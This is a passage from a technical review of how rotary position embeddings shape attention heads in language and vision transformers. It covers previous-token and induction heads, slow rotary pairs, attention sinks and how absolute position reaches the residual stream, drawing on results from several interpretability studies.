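over offsets Δ of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, where I is the identity matrix. The result, ρ, is zero if rotation makes no difference to the head at any of these offsets. Because the formula subtracts the unrotated matrix first, it also registers a match that keeps its size but changes sign.

If induction heads use slow pairs to match tokens, they should have low ρ, and they do in four fully rotary models. The rank correlation between a head's ρ and its induction score ranges from −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B to −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M. The ten strongest induction heads are in the lowest 7% of ρ values in TinyLlama-1.1B and the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

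Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations support a tendency, not a requirement, and in Mistral-7B the lowest 30% by ρ includes about 300 heads. The measure also covers everything a head might read, not only the previous-token tag. Still, the results are useful evidence that induction in trained rotary models occurs in heads that rotation disturbs little, and they come from models without Pythia's unrotated coordinates.

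### Content matching over very long contexts

Slowly rotating pairs preserve the match over longer distances, but they still rotate, so the match is eventually lost. Barbero and colleagues state in Theorem 6.1 that, in a long enough sequence, a head with a single rotary pair cannot keep nearly all its attention on a target token for every position the token could occupy.

The proof uses the fact that, given enough tokens, a pair turning at one of RoPE's speeds comes arbitrarily close to every angle. To receive more than half the attention, the target must have the highest score. If its score is positive, moving it to a suitable distance makes the score negative. If it still has the highest score, moving another token to a distance where its score is positive puts that token ahead. If the target's score is not positive, only the second move is needed. A NoPE head avoids the problem because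 moving a token does not change its score.

The theorem does not specify how long the sequence must be. With head size 64, the slowest pair reaches a quarter turn after about 11,800 tokens at base 10,000 and about 520,000 at base 500,000. At that distance, a match aligned at offset 0 contributes nothing to the attention score through that pair. Barbero and colleagues think the single-pair case is informative because the heads they studied often concentrate on one frequency. A head that uses several pairs requires a different argument, and the theorem does not apply to a head with unrotated coordinates.

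Wu and colleagues' context-length bound covers several pairs with unequal amplitudes, so it suits trained heads better. They use the term "semantic reversal" for a preference that flips with distance. In their example, "France" scores higher than "chair" for the query "country" at one distance and lower at another.

They also used cached queries and keys to diagnose models in 49 long-context task settings. The main problem was semantic reversal in reasoning tasks and, in retrieval tasks, scores that changed too little when a token moved by one position. An induction circuit is partly protected from the second problem because its tags distinguish neighboring tokens, but a retrieval task may also depend on aspects of order that the tags don't record. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) treats slow pairs as better at carrying retrieval signals and uses them to select tokens with little compute.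 Ablations at long range test the role of slow pairs in retrieval more directly.

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the coordinate pairs and leaves the rest unrotated. A model can then use the rotated pairs for position and the unrotated pairs for content. The team trained Gemma 2B models from scratch for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens, separately on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

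| Encoding | What rotates | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | Nothing | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| 0.25-RoPE | Fastest 25% of pairs | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| 0.75-RoPE | Fastest 75% of pairs | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 0.75-RoPE, reversed | Slowest 75% of pairs | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | All pairs | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | All pairs | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |

Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs closes 83% of the gap between NoPE and ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia. Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated does no harm and may help slightly. It improves on ordinary RoPE by 0.0213 on Wikipedia, but the 0.0007 improvement on FlanV2 is effectively a tie.

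The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. Under ordinary RoPE, the pairs that 0.75-RoPE leaves unrotated would turn by about 50 to 480 degrees over 8,192 tokens, so many of them would stay usable over much of the context. Perplexity also averages over all predictions, and few of those depend on copying from thousands of tokens back. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger benefit at longer contexts but lacked the compute to check. The p = 0.25 setting, which Gemma 4 uses in only some of its layers, did worse than ordinary RoPE in this experiment.

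## What trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models show about position-based heads

In theory, a rotary head can attend to the previous token by keeping its queries and keys constant and setting the phases of its fast pairs. Several groups have checked whether heads in trained models work this way. They agree that fast pairs pick out the previous token. Their accounts of the medium and slow pairs seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

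### How Gemma 7B uses its rotary pairs

Each head in Gemma 7B has 256 coordinates, which form 128 rotary pairs that rotate at speeds from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001. Barbero and colleagues ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the query and key vectors within each pair. A pair's contribution to the attention score is at most the product of its query and key lengths, so a pair with very short vectors has little effect, whatever its speed.

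In every layer, most of the length lies on the slow pairs when averaged over the layer's 16 heads. The first and last layers also use the fast pairs somewhat. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, show no such pattern, so rotation is the likely cause. Prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python and arithmetic gave nearly the same result.

In Gemma's first layer, heads 5 and 8 rely unusually heavily on fast pairs, especially in their keys. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, apparently whatever the tokens are. Heavy use of the fastest pairs reliably indicates such heads elsewhere in the model too. A head that attends only to the current token has no clear benefit, since the residual stream already carries that token's information. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this head may be a training "bug".

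They then compared each score with the highest score that vectors of the same lengths could produce. The current token reached roughly 70 to 80% of that maximum in head 5, but the previous token reached only 18 to 45% in head 8, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning a one-token rotation in every pair. Head 8 therefore only loosely fits the theoretical construction, where every pair lines up, but it still works well. Over the seven tokens they report, the previous token outscores the current one by at least 10.6, which gives it at least about 40,000 times the weight.

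Barbero and colleagues repeated the length measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a context of 128,000 tokens and uses a base of 500,000 instead of Gemma's 10,000. Most of the length is again on slow pairs. The bands of long vectors begin at about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with 0.0006 in Gemma. These speeds are close even though the bases differ fiftyfold, which suggests that a higher base helps by giving the model more pairs that are slow enough. They also found a last-layer head that uses fast pairs to attend to the current token, but they reported no previous-token head.

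### The apostrophe head

A single head can use both a token's content and its position to decide where to attend. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B in which a token directly after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, as "m" does in "I'm". Every other token attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker at the start of the input. This is because an apostrophe one position back gets an attention score of about 7, BOS gets about 2, and everything else gets between 0 and −12.

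The fast pairs are active in this head, and Barbero and colleagues think they restrict it to apostrophes exactly one position back. They traced the BOS default to a slow pair that turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. In this pair, all ordinary tokens have nearly the same query, about (−4.1, 11.3), and nearly the same key, about (11.2, −3.5), and their dot product is −85.5. The BOS key is about (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is +24.9. After the model divides by 16, the square root of the head size, this pair alone gives BOS an attention score about 6.9 higher than an ordinary token's.

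Rotation changes these values slowly. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, Gemma's full context length, the same vectors give about +20 for BOS and −102 for an ordinary token. An ordinary token near the start of the text would not match BOS until a distance of about 12,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues expect the mechanism to fail on long enough sequences, and by this arithmetic it does so only beyond the model's context length.

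### Previous-token heads in three model families

Cheng and colleagues searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for heads that attend at a fixed offset. They call a head's mean attention to the token at a given offset its slash score, because this pattern appears as a diagonal line on an attention map. They used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They excluded the first four positions, which draw unusually high attention, and selected heads with a slash score of at least 0.1.

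This threshold of 0.1 is high compared with uniform attention, which would give each token about 0.0002 late in the prompt. But it is low for the previous-token head of an induction circuit, which should score close to 1. A head that just passes puts 90% of its attention on other tokens. At offset 1, the lists contain 39 heads in Gemma, 50 in Llama and 86 in Qwen. These are roughly 5 to 11% of each model's heads, and they are spread from the first layer to the last.

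The table shows two of the strongest previous-token heads in each model. L0H7 means head 7 of layer 0, counting from zero, so Gemma's L0H7 is probably the head that Barbero and colleagues call head 8.

| Head | Slash score on text | Slash score on random tokens | Top share, queries | Top share, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
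| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

For the random-token test, Cheng and colleagues drew every token uniformly from the model's vocabulary. The pattern persisted, so it does not depend on meaningful text. Most scores rose, which suggests that these heads are not purely positional, because a head that responded only to the offset would score the same on random tokens as on real text. The score of Gemma's L13H3 more than doubles, so content in real text must draw much of its attention away from the previous token.

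The top share measures how close a head's queries or keys are to constant before rotation. Cheng and colleagues stacked a head's queries for all tokens into a matrix and calculated the share of its total squared size that lies along a single direction. A share of 1 means that the matrix is rank-one, with all the queries on one line. In each model, the average top share across the selected heads exceeds 0.9 for either the queries or the keys. The residual-stream vectors that feed the strongest heads have top shares of only 0.17 to 0.46. In Gemma's L0H7, two directions account for 95% of the queries' squared size, compared with 180 directions for the residual stream. The lengths of the queries and keys also vary little from token to token.

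Theoretical constructions usually assume that both queries and keys are constant, but in many heads the data support this for only one of the two. In Qwen's L21H15, for example, about 29% of the keys' squared norm lies outside their main direction. Content could therefore affect the attention score, which may be why the head does better on random tokens.

A compression test also suggests that the smaller directions matter. Cheng and colleagues simplified the query and key matrices of heads that use few directions, whether or not those heads attend at a fixed offset. The average LongBench score hardly changed, from 37.80 to 37.84 in Qwen and from 38.60 to 38.00 in Llama, but the score on code fell from 63.7 to 57.1 in Qwen and from 49.3 to 36.0 in Llama.

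### Where the constant queries and keys come from

Cheng and colleagues looked for the source of this constancy in layer 0, where the residual stream contains only the token embedding and they could test the whole vocabulary. Neither the embeddings nor the weight matrices are close to rank one on their own, so the constancy must come from how they combine.

In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie near a cone, as the convergence theorem assumes. The query and key matrices pick out the cone's axis, which is the constant direction the theory needs, and largely suppress other directions. In Gemma's L0H7, one direction of the weight matrix accounts on average for 95% of a token's squared query length and 98% of its squared key length. For Llama's L0H2, the figures are 86% and 74%, so the cone describes that head less accurately.

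The same measurement gives only 26% and 17% for Qwen's L0H6. Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias vector to every query and key after the matrix multiplication. The biases are the same for every token, and in these layer-0 heads they are much longer than the part that depends on the token. Qwen's queries and keys can therefore be nearly constant without a constant direction in the residual stream. RoPE rotates the biases along with the rest of the query or key.

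The explanation is less certain for later layers. Llama's L14H26 has nearly constant queries, but the residual stream at that point also contains the output of 14 earlier layers, and Cheng and colleagues did not trace which part of the stream the head reads. Qwen's biases could play the same role at any depth.

### Fast pairs set the offset

Cheng and colleagues tested which pairs produce the pattern by dividing them into fast, medium and slow thirds and stopping the rotation of six pairs in one third at a time. In Gemma's L0H7, this cut the slash score from 0.904 to 0.043 for the fast pairs, but only to 0.902 for the medium or slow pairs. The three strongest previous-token heads in Llama and Qwen responded similarly, each keeping 10 to 20% of its score when six fast pairs stopped rotating, 85 to 99% when six medium pairs did and at least 98% when six slow pairs did.

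Two of Gemma's heads do not fit this pattern. L13H3 fell from 0.333 to 0.274 whichever third of the rotation speeds the test changed, and L19H13's drop was also the same for each third. These identical drops don't show which speeds matter, and they may be an artifact of how the test recomputed the scores.

While designing an image and video model without position encoding, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (*Chimera*, 2026) examined the strongest previous-token head in Qwen3-4B. This head gives its highest attention to the previous token at 98.5% of positions in a 1,024-token passage. The researchers averaged its queries and keys over the passage and split the resulting score into one cosine per pair of rotated dimensions. The cosine for the fastest-rotating pair peaks at an offset of about 1. The pairs with the largest amplitudes rotate so slowly that they add almost the same amount at every offset.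 The pair with the single largest amplitude adds little at any offset, because its average query and key are nearly perpendicular.

Most of the query and key length in Gemma can be in slow pairs even though its previous-token head depends on fast ones, because a pair's effect on which offset is selected depends on how fast it turns as well as how long its vectors are. Long vectors in a pair therefore do not show that the pair selects the offset. If the query and key lengths in a slow pair multiply to 100 and the pair turns by 0.0002 radians per token, its contribution to the attention score changes by at most 0.02 from one token to the next. A pair with a product of only 2 that turns by a full radian per token can change the score by as much as 1.9. Averaging over all 16 heads of a layer also hides the few heads that use fast pairs heavily.

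*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) reports further support for the theoretical construction from Phi-1, a small model that rotates half of each head's coordinates. In the heads where the fastest-rotating pair has its longest keys, the angle between the average query and the average key is about 1 radian, which is the one-token offset the construction requires.

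### Medium pairs and the limits of short range

The evidence on medium pairs is harder to compare, partly because the label covers different speeds. In Llama3-8B, the third of pairs that Cheng and colleagues call medium rotate at about 0.013 to 0.0002 radians per token, so the slowest overlap with the bands where Barbero and colleagues found long vectors in Llama 3.1. Cheng and colleagues found that medium pairs play a modest role in some heads. For example, removing six of the medium rotations from Qwen's L0H6 lowered its slash score from 0.655 to 0.558. Barbero and colleagues report that vectors in the middle of the range are much shorter on average, but caution that they are not zero and could still matter.

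Urrutia and colleagues also seem to disagree about the fastest pairs. They scored how positional and how symbolic heads are in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models. A symbolic head's attention follows a key's content when that content moves. Symbolic heads relied on slow pairs and positional heads on moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs were associated with heads that scored high on both measures, and they prove that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention is nearly uniform.

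Urrutia and colleagues used prompts containing 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped blocks of each prompt and compared the final token's average attention to each block before and after the swap. This test was not designed to detect a preference for the previous token. If a block is at least as long as one statement, the fastest pair completes about a full circle or more within it, so most of that pair's effect averages out and its attention looks uniform. Moderately fast pairs vary slowly enough for the test to detect. The results are therefore compatible with fast pairs selecting a single neighboring token.

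In practice, heads seem to select sharply by position only at short range. Ge and colleagues searched every head in Qwen3-4B for attention that peaks at a given offset. The best head for offset 2 peaked there at 56% of positions, but the best head for offset 10 did so at only 7%. Cheng and colleagues found heads in Llama and Qwen with consistent peaks more than 500 tokens back, but the slash scores of these heads are around 0.001. In theory, a head can peak sharply at any offset, so sharp long-range peaks are either of little use to these models or difficult to learn.

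### What the largest queries and keys do

The long vectors on slow pairs must serve some other purpose. Jonasson studied them in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and found that many belong to pairs he calls rotary offset features. The contribution of such a pair to the score, calculated from the average query and key, is higher at distance zero than at any other distance in the context.

Let φ be the counterclockwise angle from the average query to the average key, θ the pair's speed and L the context length. At distance p, the pair's contribution is proportional to cos(φ − pθ). For this to stay below its starting value across the whole context, the pair has to turn by less than a full circle:

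θ < 2π / L.

The contribution must also start by falling, which requires φ to be more than half a turn. It reaches its lowest point when φ − pθ equals π and returns to its starting value after the pair has turned by 2φ − 2π. The context must end before then, so

φ > π + Lθ/2.

Jonasson checked both conditions on pairs with an average key length above 9. The speed condition held for at least 99% of them in each model, although only about 30% of all pairs are that slow. The angle condition held for 94% in Phi-1, 79% in Llama-2-7B and 68% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Relaxing it by 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, raised all three figures to at least 94%. The bounds therefore describe the large pairs well, though many narrowly violate the angle limit.

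In one Phi-1 head, such a pair lowers every nearby score by about 35. This reduction is almost constant over the first 50 tokens, so it has little effect on the softmax there. The slow pair does not determine which offset the head favors, but it lowers the false peaks that appear farther away, where the faster pairs line up again by chance. Without it, the head would attend to some distant tokens that normally receive little attention.

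The same pair also creates attention sinks, tokens that collect a large share of attention from many positions. Among more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break have keys with a positive dot product with the average query in this pair. Gemma's apostrophe head similarly attends to BOS by default, and the slow pair that produces this default also meets Jonasson's definition. For ordinary tokens, the slow pair's dot product starts at −85.5, falls to about −141 and rises only to −102 by the end of the context.

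Jin and colleagues describe "massive values", which are large numbers concentrated in certain query and key coordinates of RoPE models. They found that disturbing these values significantly harms tasks that depend on information in the context. Jonasson and Cheng and colleagues both discuss this work, and Jonasson says that he and Jin and colleagues found large values in rotary pairs independently at about the same time.

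Massive values and rotary offset features probably share many of the same coordinates, but a massive value is defined by size alone, while a rotary offset feature is defined by how its contribution changes with distance. Some large pairs in Llama-2-7B fail even the relaxed angle condition, and a large value in a fast-rotating pair would not count as an offset feature. Jonasson did not test whether offset features account for the damage that Jin and colleagues observed.

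In *FASA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well each pair's choice of tokens matches the whole head's. They compared the 256 tokens that each pair scores highest with the 256 that the full head scores highest. Most pairs showed little agreement with the head, but a few agreed much more, and these were largely the same across tasks. The best 8 of the 64 pairs in each head recovered 49% of the head's top tokens, and the best 16 recovered 60%. Content selection therefore seems to depend heavily, though not entirely, on a small group of pairs. Wang and colleagues chose these pairs by agreement rather than vector size, which they consider a poor guide to importance.

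Ge and colleagues found the same split in the image model FLUX.2 and the video model Wan2.2. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) similarly reports that fast pairs in diffusion transformers favor nearby positions, while slow pairs support matching by meaning.

These studies mainly examine where heads attend. They don't trace what a previous-token head writes into the residual stream or whether an induction head uses it. Cheng and colleagues treat the previous-token head as one half of an induction circuit but don't pair any of the heads they found with an induction head. A head could attend perfectly to the previous token and still write something that no later head reads. To establish K-composition, an experimenter has to change the earlier head's output and test whether the later head's attention changes.

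## Whether position reaches the residual stream in rotary models

A previous-token head could pass on the previous token's identity, its relative position (one place back), or its absolute position. K-composition needs only the identity, while pointer-style Q-composition needs an absolute position. RoPE adds no position vector to the residual stream, but trained rotary models still develop an absolute position signal there.

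### What a previous-token head can write

A head at position m that puts all its attention on position m−1 adds the unrotated vector W_O W_V xₘ₋₁ to the residual stream. In the first layer, xₘ₋₁ is just a token embedding, so the head can pass on only the identity of the previous token.

A previous-token head does not need a separate signal to mark its output as coming from one position back. The head always attends to the previous position, so whatever it writes into its output directions comes from there, and training can build that convention into the weights of later heads. An added vector meaning "one back" would be the same at every position and would give later heads no new information.

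Absolute position can enter the head's output if earlier layers have put it into xₘ₋₁ and W_V doesn't filter it out. It can also enter through the attention weights, since real heads spread some attention over tokens other than the previous one, and the number of visible tokens grows with position. In the extreme case, at the first token, the head has no previous token to attend to, so it must attend to the first token itself, and its output there can differ from its output everywhere else.

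### How the causal mask creates a position signal

The early evidence came from models with no position encoding (NoPE). In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a token's position from each layer's output. Their NoPE model had 1.3 billion parameters and read 1,024 tokens at a time. The probe started at chance but could detect position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors, although its predictions became less precise later in the sequence.

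Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each one. A model trained with neither a causal mask nor a position encoding failed to learn, reaching a perplexity of 147 on masked words, compared with about 4 when it had an encoding. They also shuffled the tokens before a target word in the NoPE model, which raised the loss from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model uses word order, but not that it uses absolute position, because shuffling also changes relative order.

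A simple case shows how the mask can create the signal. Suppose a head averages all the tokens so far with equal weights, and their value vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Its output at position k has length 1/√k, and the cosine similarity between its outputs at an earlier position k and a later position l is

√(k/l).

This gives a similarity of about 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, whose averages share most of their terms, and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the similarity is 0.9995, so the signal is too coarse there to separate neighbors easily.

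An earlier explanation by Chi and colleagues relied on the shrinking vector length. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that similarity between neighbors is the better explanation. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector, which would happen about half the time by chance. In small untrained NoPE models, it happened at least 97% of the time after the first attention layer. In models trained on tasks such as reversing digits, the rate was 80 to 95% after that layer and stayed above 75% throughout. Vector lengths followed position less reliably after training, and in one trained model their order had reversed by the last layer. The models had about 10 million parameters and read strings of around 20 characters, so the result is stronger evidence of how the signal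 can arise than of how large models use it.

Rotary language models have the same causal mask. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that the mask produces position-dependent attention scores by the second layer, even in a transformer with no learned weights and no position encoding. They then simulated the same transformer with RoPE. From the second layer on, its scores no longer depended only on the offset between query and key, and the scores for the earliest keys differed most from the rest. Without the mask, the scores depended only on the offset.

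Kim and colleagues found the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged attention scores over 1,000 passages and subtracted the mean score for each offset. The first layer showed no such pattern, as expected, since the residual stream there contains only token embeddings. In later layers, the remaining differences were between about −1 and 1, while typical scores ranged from −10 to 10. Raising a score by 1 multiplies the ratio of its attention weight to another by about 2.7, so the effect is large enough to matter, though they did not establish whether it affects performance.

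*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) probed for absolute position in bidirectional text encoders, which have no causal mask. The probes explained 6 to 32% of the variation in a rotary encoder, depending on the layer, and 99% in the first two layers of an encoder with absolute position vectors. This gap suggests that the causal mask supplies much of the position signal in rotary language models.

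### Measuring absolute position in attention scores

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how far real heads depart from a purely relative pattern. For each head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of query position i and key position j from 256-token Wikipedia passages. They fitted the scores in two ways:

- The baseline has one free parameter for every offset i − j, so it can fit any relative pattern, including a sum of cosines.
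- The full model adds i and j themselves as linear predictors.

The leakage is the share of the variance that the full model explains beyond the baseline. Because the baseline already accounts for i − j, the two added predictors detect only a linear trend with position at a fixed offset, so the measure could miss a more complicated dependence on absolute position.

The highest leakage in any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. The average was much lower (0.012 in Llama-3.2-1B) and nearly the same on random tokens. Absolute position therefore has a detectable but usually small effect on the scores.

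Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage to two sources, starting with the causal mask. Even if the score depends only on the offset, through some function f, the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ exp(f(d)),

where the sum runs over every available offset d. This denominator gains a term with each new token, so the weight depends on absolute position. The other source is position-dependent content in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys before rotation.

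To separate the sources, they removed the mask so that every token could attend to the whole passage. In other tests, they turned off all the rotations ("identity-RoPE") or randomly reassigned the rotation speeds among the dimensions ("scrambled-RoPE"). They did not retrain the models. The table gives the mean leakage across heads.

| Model | Original | No causal mask | Identity-RoPE | Scrambled-RoPE |
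|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 |

Removing the mask cut the leakage to between 9% and 35% of its original value. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the leakage that disappeared to the mask. Disrupting the rotations raised the leakage two- to threefold, which they take as a sign that RoPE normally obscures position-dependent content in the queries and keys. However, the offset probably explains less of the variance without working rotations, so the same trend with absolute position accounts for a larger share. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the rise.

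The contributions of the mask and the residual stream are not fully separate, because the part assigned to the mask also passes through the residual stream. The leakage measure uses scores before the softmax, which a head's own softmax denominator can't affect. The mask can therefore affect these scores only through earlier layers, whose outputs vary with the number of visible tokens and feed into later queries and keys.

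The ablations show that the mask matters in all three models, but they don't give a reliable percentage for each source. In Mistral, the leakage without the mask is 12% of the original in the overall average, but the layer-by-layer ratios run from about 50% to 90%, so these figures can't all describe the same sample of heads and positions. The models were also trained with a mask, so removing it produces activations unlike any in training.

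Leakage is strongest near the start of the text. It is 0.25 to 0.31 for queries among the first five tokens, about 0.07 for the next seven, about 0.03 for the following thirteen, and below 0.02 after that. This pattern is consistent with the denominator changing fastest at the start. The first token may also contribute directly, since it is a large share of the keys available to early queries.

### The first token as an anchor

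Under causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream at every layer is a fixed function of its own embedding. Llama and Mistral begin each input with the same BOS token, and Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that its vector was identical across eight prompts at every layer they checked. The vector was also about 14 times as long as a typical vector in the middle of the text.

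This fixed vector can help mark position because the first token is usually an attention sink. A head that attends to it adds nearly the same vector at every later position, scaled by the share of attention the first token receives. If that share changes as the text grows, so does the size of the added vector. Qwen adds no BOS token, so the vector depends on which token comes first. In two of its layer-5 heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output.

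The attention sink depends more on the BOS token than on position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS eight places to the right, the strongest sink moved with it in both Llama and Mistral. A head that relies on the sink therefore uses BOS as a marker, and BOS marks the start of the text only because it is normally placed there.

Without the mask, some leakage remained for the first five queries in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's reduced it by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068, and changing the first token's vector only at layer 11 reduced it by 22%. A distinctive first token therefore contributes to the leakage. The experiment doesn't directly test the fixed path that the token follows under causal attention, because without the mask the token can attend to the rest of the text and its vector no longer depends only on its embedding. Ruscio and colleagues could not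 trace the 60% that remained after the BOS replacement.

The signal was also hard to remove with targeted interventions. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the single direction that best predicted position lowered the average leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most strongly to the sink lowered the leakage by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%.

*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a different method that also points to the first few tokens. The researchers averaged the hidden state at each position over 32,000 texts. This cancels most of the content, which varies from text to text, and leaves a positional vector. Subtracting this vector from a particular hidden state gives the content part.

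They applied the method to versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further with different position encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, with or without RoPE. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole 2,048-token context. In versions whose heads could see only the preceding 512 tokens, the number of distinct vectors grew by about 512 per layer. One would expect this growth if the signal starts with the first tokens and spreads forward one attention window per layer.

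Dong and colleagues tested whether later tokens depend on this anchor by removing different parts of the first few tokens' value vectors. They split each positional vector into a mean shared by all positions and a "positional basis" specific to that position. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Original | Whole value removed | Positional vector removed | Only positional basis removed |
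|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama with RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 | 12.28 | over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | 17.20 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | 37.92 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 217.13 |

In TinyLlama, which uses rotary embeddings, removing the positional basis from the first four tokens changed the positional vectors of tokens after position 256 so much that their cosine similarity to the originals fell to 0.17. Removing it from tokens 4 to 256 instead left the similarity at 0.99 and perplexity at 6.11.

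The huge perplexities are weak evidence that the models need position information, though the first tokens clearly matter. Removing the whole value also removes the positional basis, yet it does far less damage. Removing only the basis leaves the shared mean in place. Because many heads attend heavily to the first token, they would then add this mean to nearly every position instead of the quite different vector they normally add, which alone could ruin the predictions.

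Dong and colleagues also removed the positional vectors from the queries and keys of TinyLlama, a rotary model. Attention to the first tokens dropped sharply, and the decay of attention with distance flattened. Some of the decay that researchers attribute to RoPE may therefore come from position-dependent content in the residual stream.

### How much position the residual stream holds

Position takes up much less of the residual stream in a rotary model than in GPT-2. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used a similar averaging method and compared the size of the position part with the size of the whole hidden state, after subtracting the overall mean. Averaged over layers, the ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the text. In Llama 2, the position part occupied only about nine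 dimensions. The value projection of a previous-token head could easily filter out so few dimensions.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) gives a more direct indication of what a head could copy. It studies a model with several strong previous-token heads and multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's vector into a smaller bottleneck vector and computes the values from that. At layer 12, a linear probe on the residual stream identified the correct one of 16 position ranges 37% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On the bottleneck vector, accuracy was only 22%. The same kind of probe recovered the token's identity 97% of the time from the residual stream and 73% from the bottleneck. Heads in that layer could therefore copy token identity far more accurately than position.

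*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) finds that when the same input is repeated 64 times at intervals of 2,048 tokens, the queries are identical before rotation, but small differences between hidden states at different positions grow through the layers. Rotation can therefore affect later residual streams by changing which values each head mixes.

### Rotary vision models

In image models, rotation can produce an absolute position signal without a causal mask. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, studied models that divide an image into a grid of patches. The rotary models among them rotate queries and keys according to each patch's row and column. The researchers shuffled the patches' content so that only the encoding could reveal position. Models with learned absolute embeddings had a position signal from the input onward, while rotary models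 started with none and reached 68 to 100% of their peak signal by the fifth of twelve blocks.

The researchers then turned off the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the last six. By the final block, the four rotary models had recovered 50 to 71% of the spatial structure that the rotations normally provide. Each block applies the rotations again, so attention in later blocks can rebuild the missing structure. But in the models with learned embeddings, the signal did not return after the researchers removed about 20 position features near the input.

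Rotation encodes only offsets, so a model needs a fixed landmark in the image to recover absolute position. Mannes and colleagues found this landmark at the border, where probes identified a patch's row or column with 95 to 100% accuracy, compared with 14 to 56% in the interior. At the left edge, a head that attends one patch to the left has no patch to attend to, much as a previous-token head has no earlier token to attend to at the start of a text. In a 14-by-14 grid, 52 of the 196 patches lie on the border, while a text has only two ends, which may be why the rotary text encoder recovered so little positional information.

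The rebuilding test would be harder to interpret in a language model, because the causal mask would still provide positional information when the rotations were turned off.

### Whether induction uses the signal

The closest evidence that rotary language models use such a signal comes from *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026). In one of its tasks, a prompt lists 20 objects in boxes and asks which box contains a particular object. The researchers replaced part of the model's residual stream with the corresponding part from a second prompt, whose answer was at a different place in the list. The model had used the item's place if it then chose the box at that place in the original list, and content if its answer followed the object or the box's name.

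Across 29 tasks of this kind, relying on place in the list was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that used RoPE in every layer. Its share reached 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. In each of nine models that varied the position encoding between layers, one of the two content-based mechanisms was more common than place in the list.

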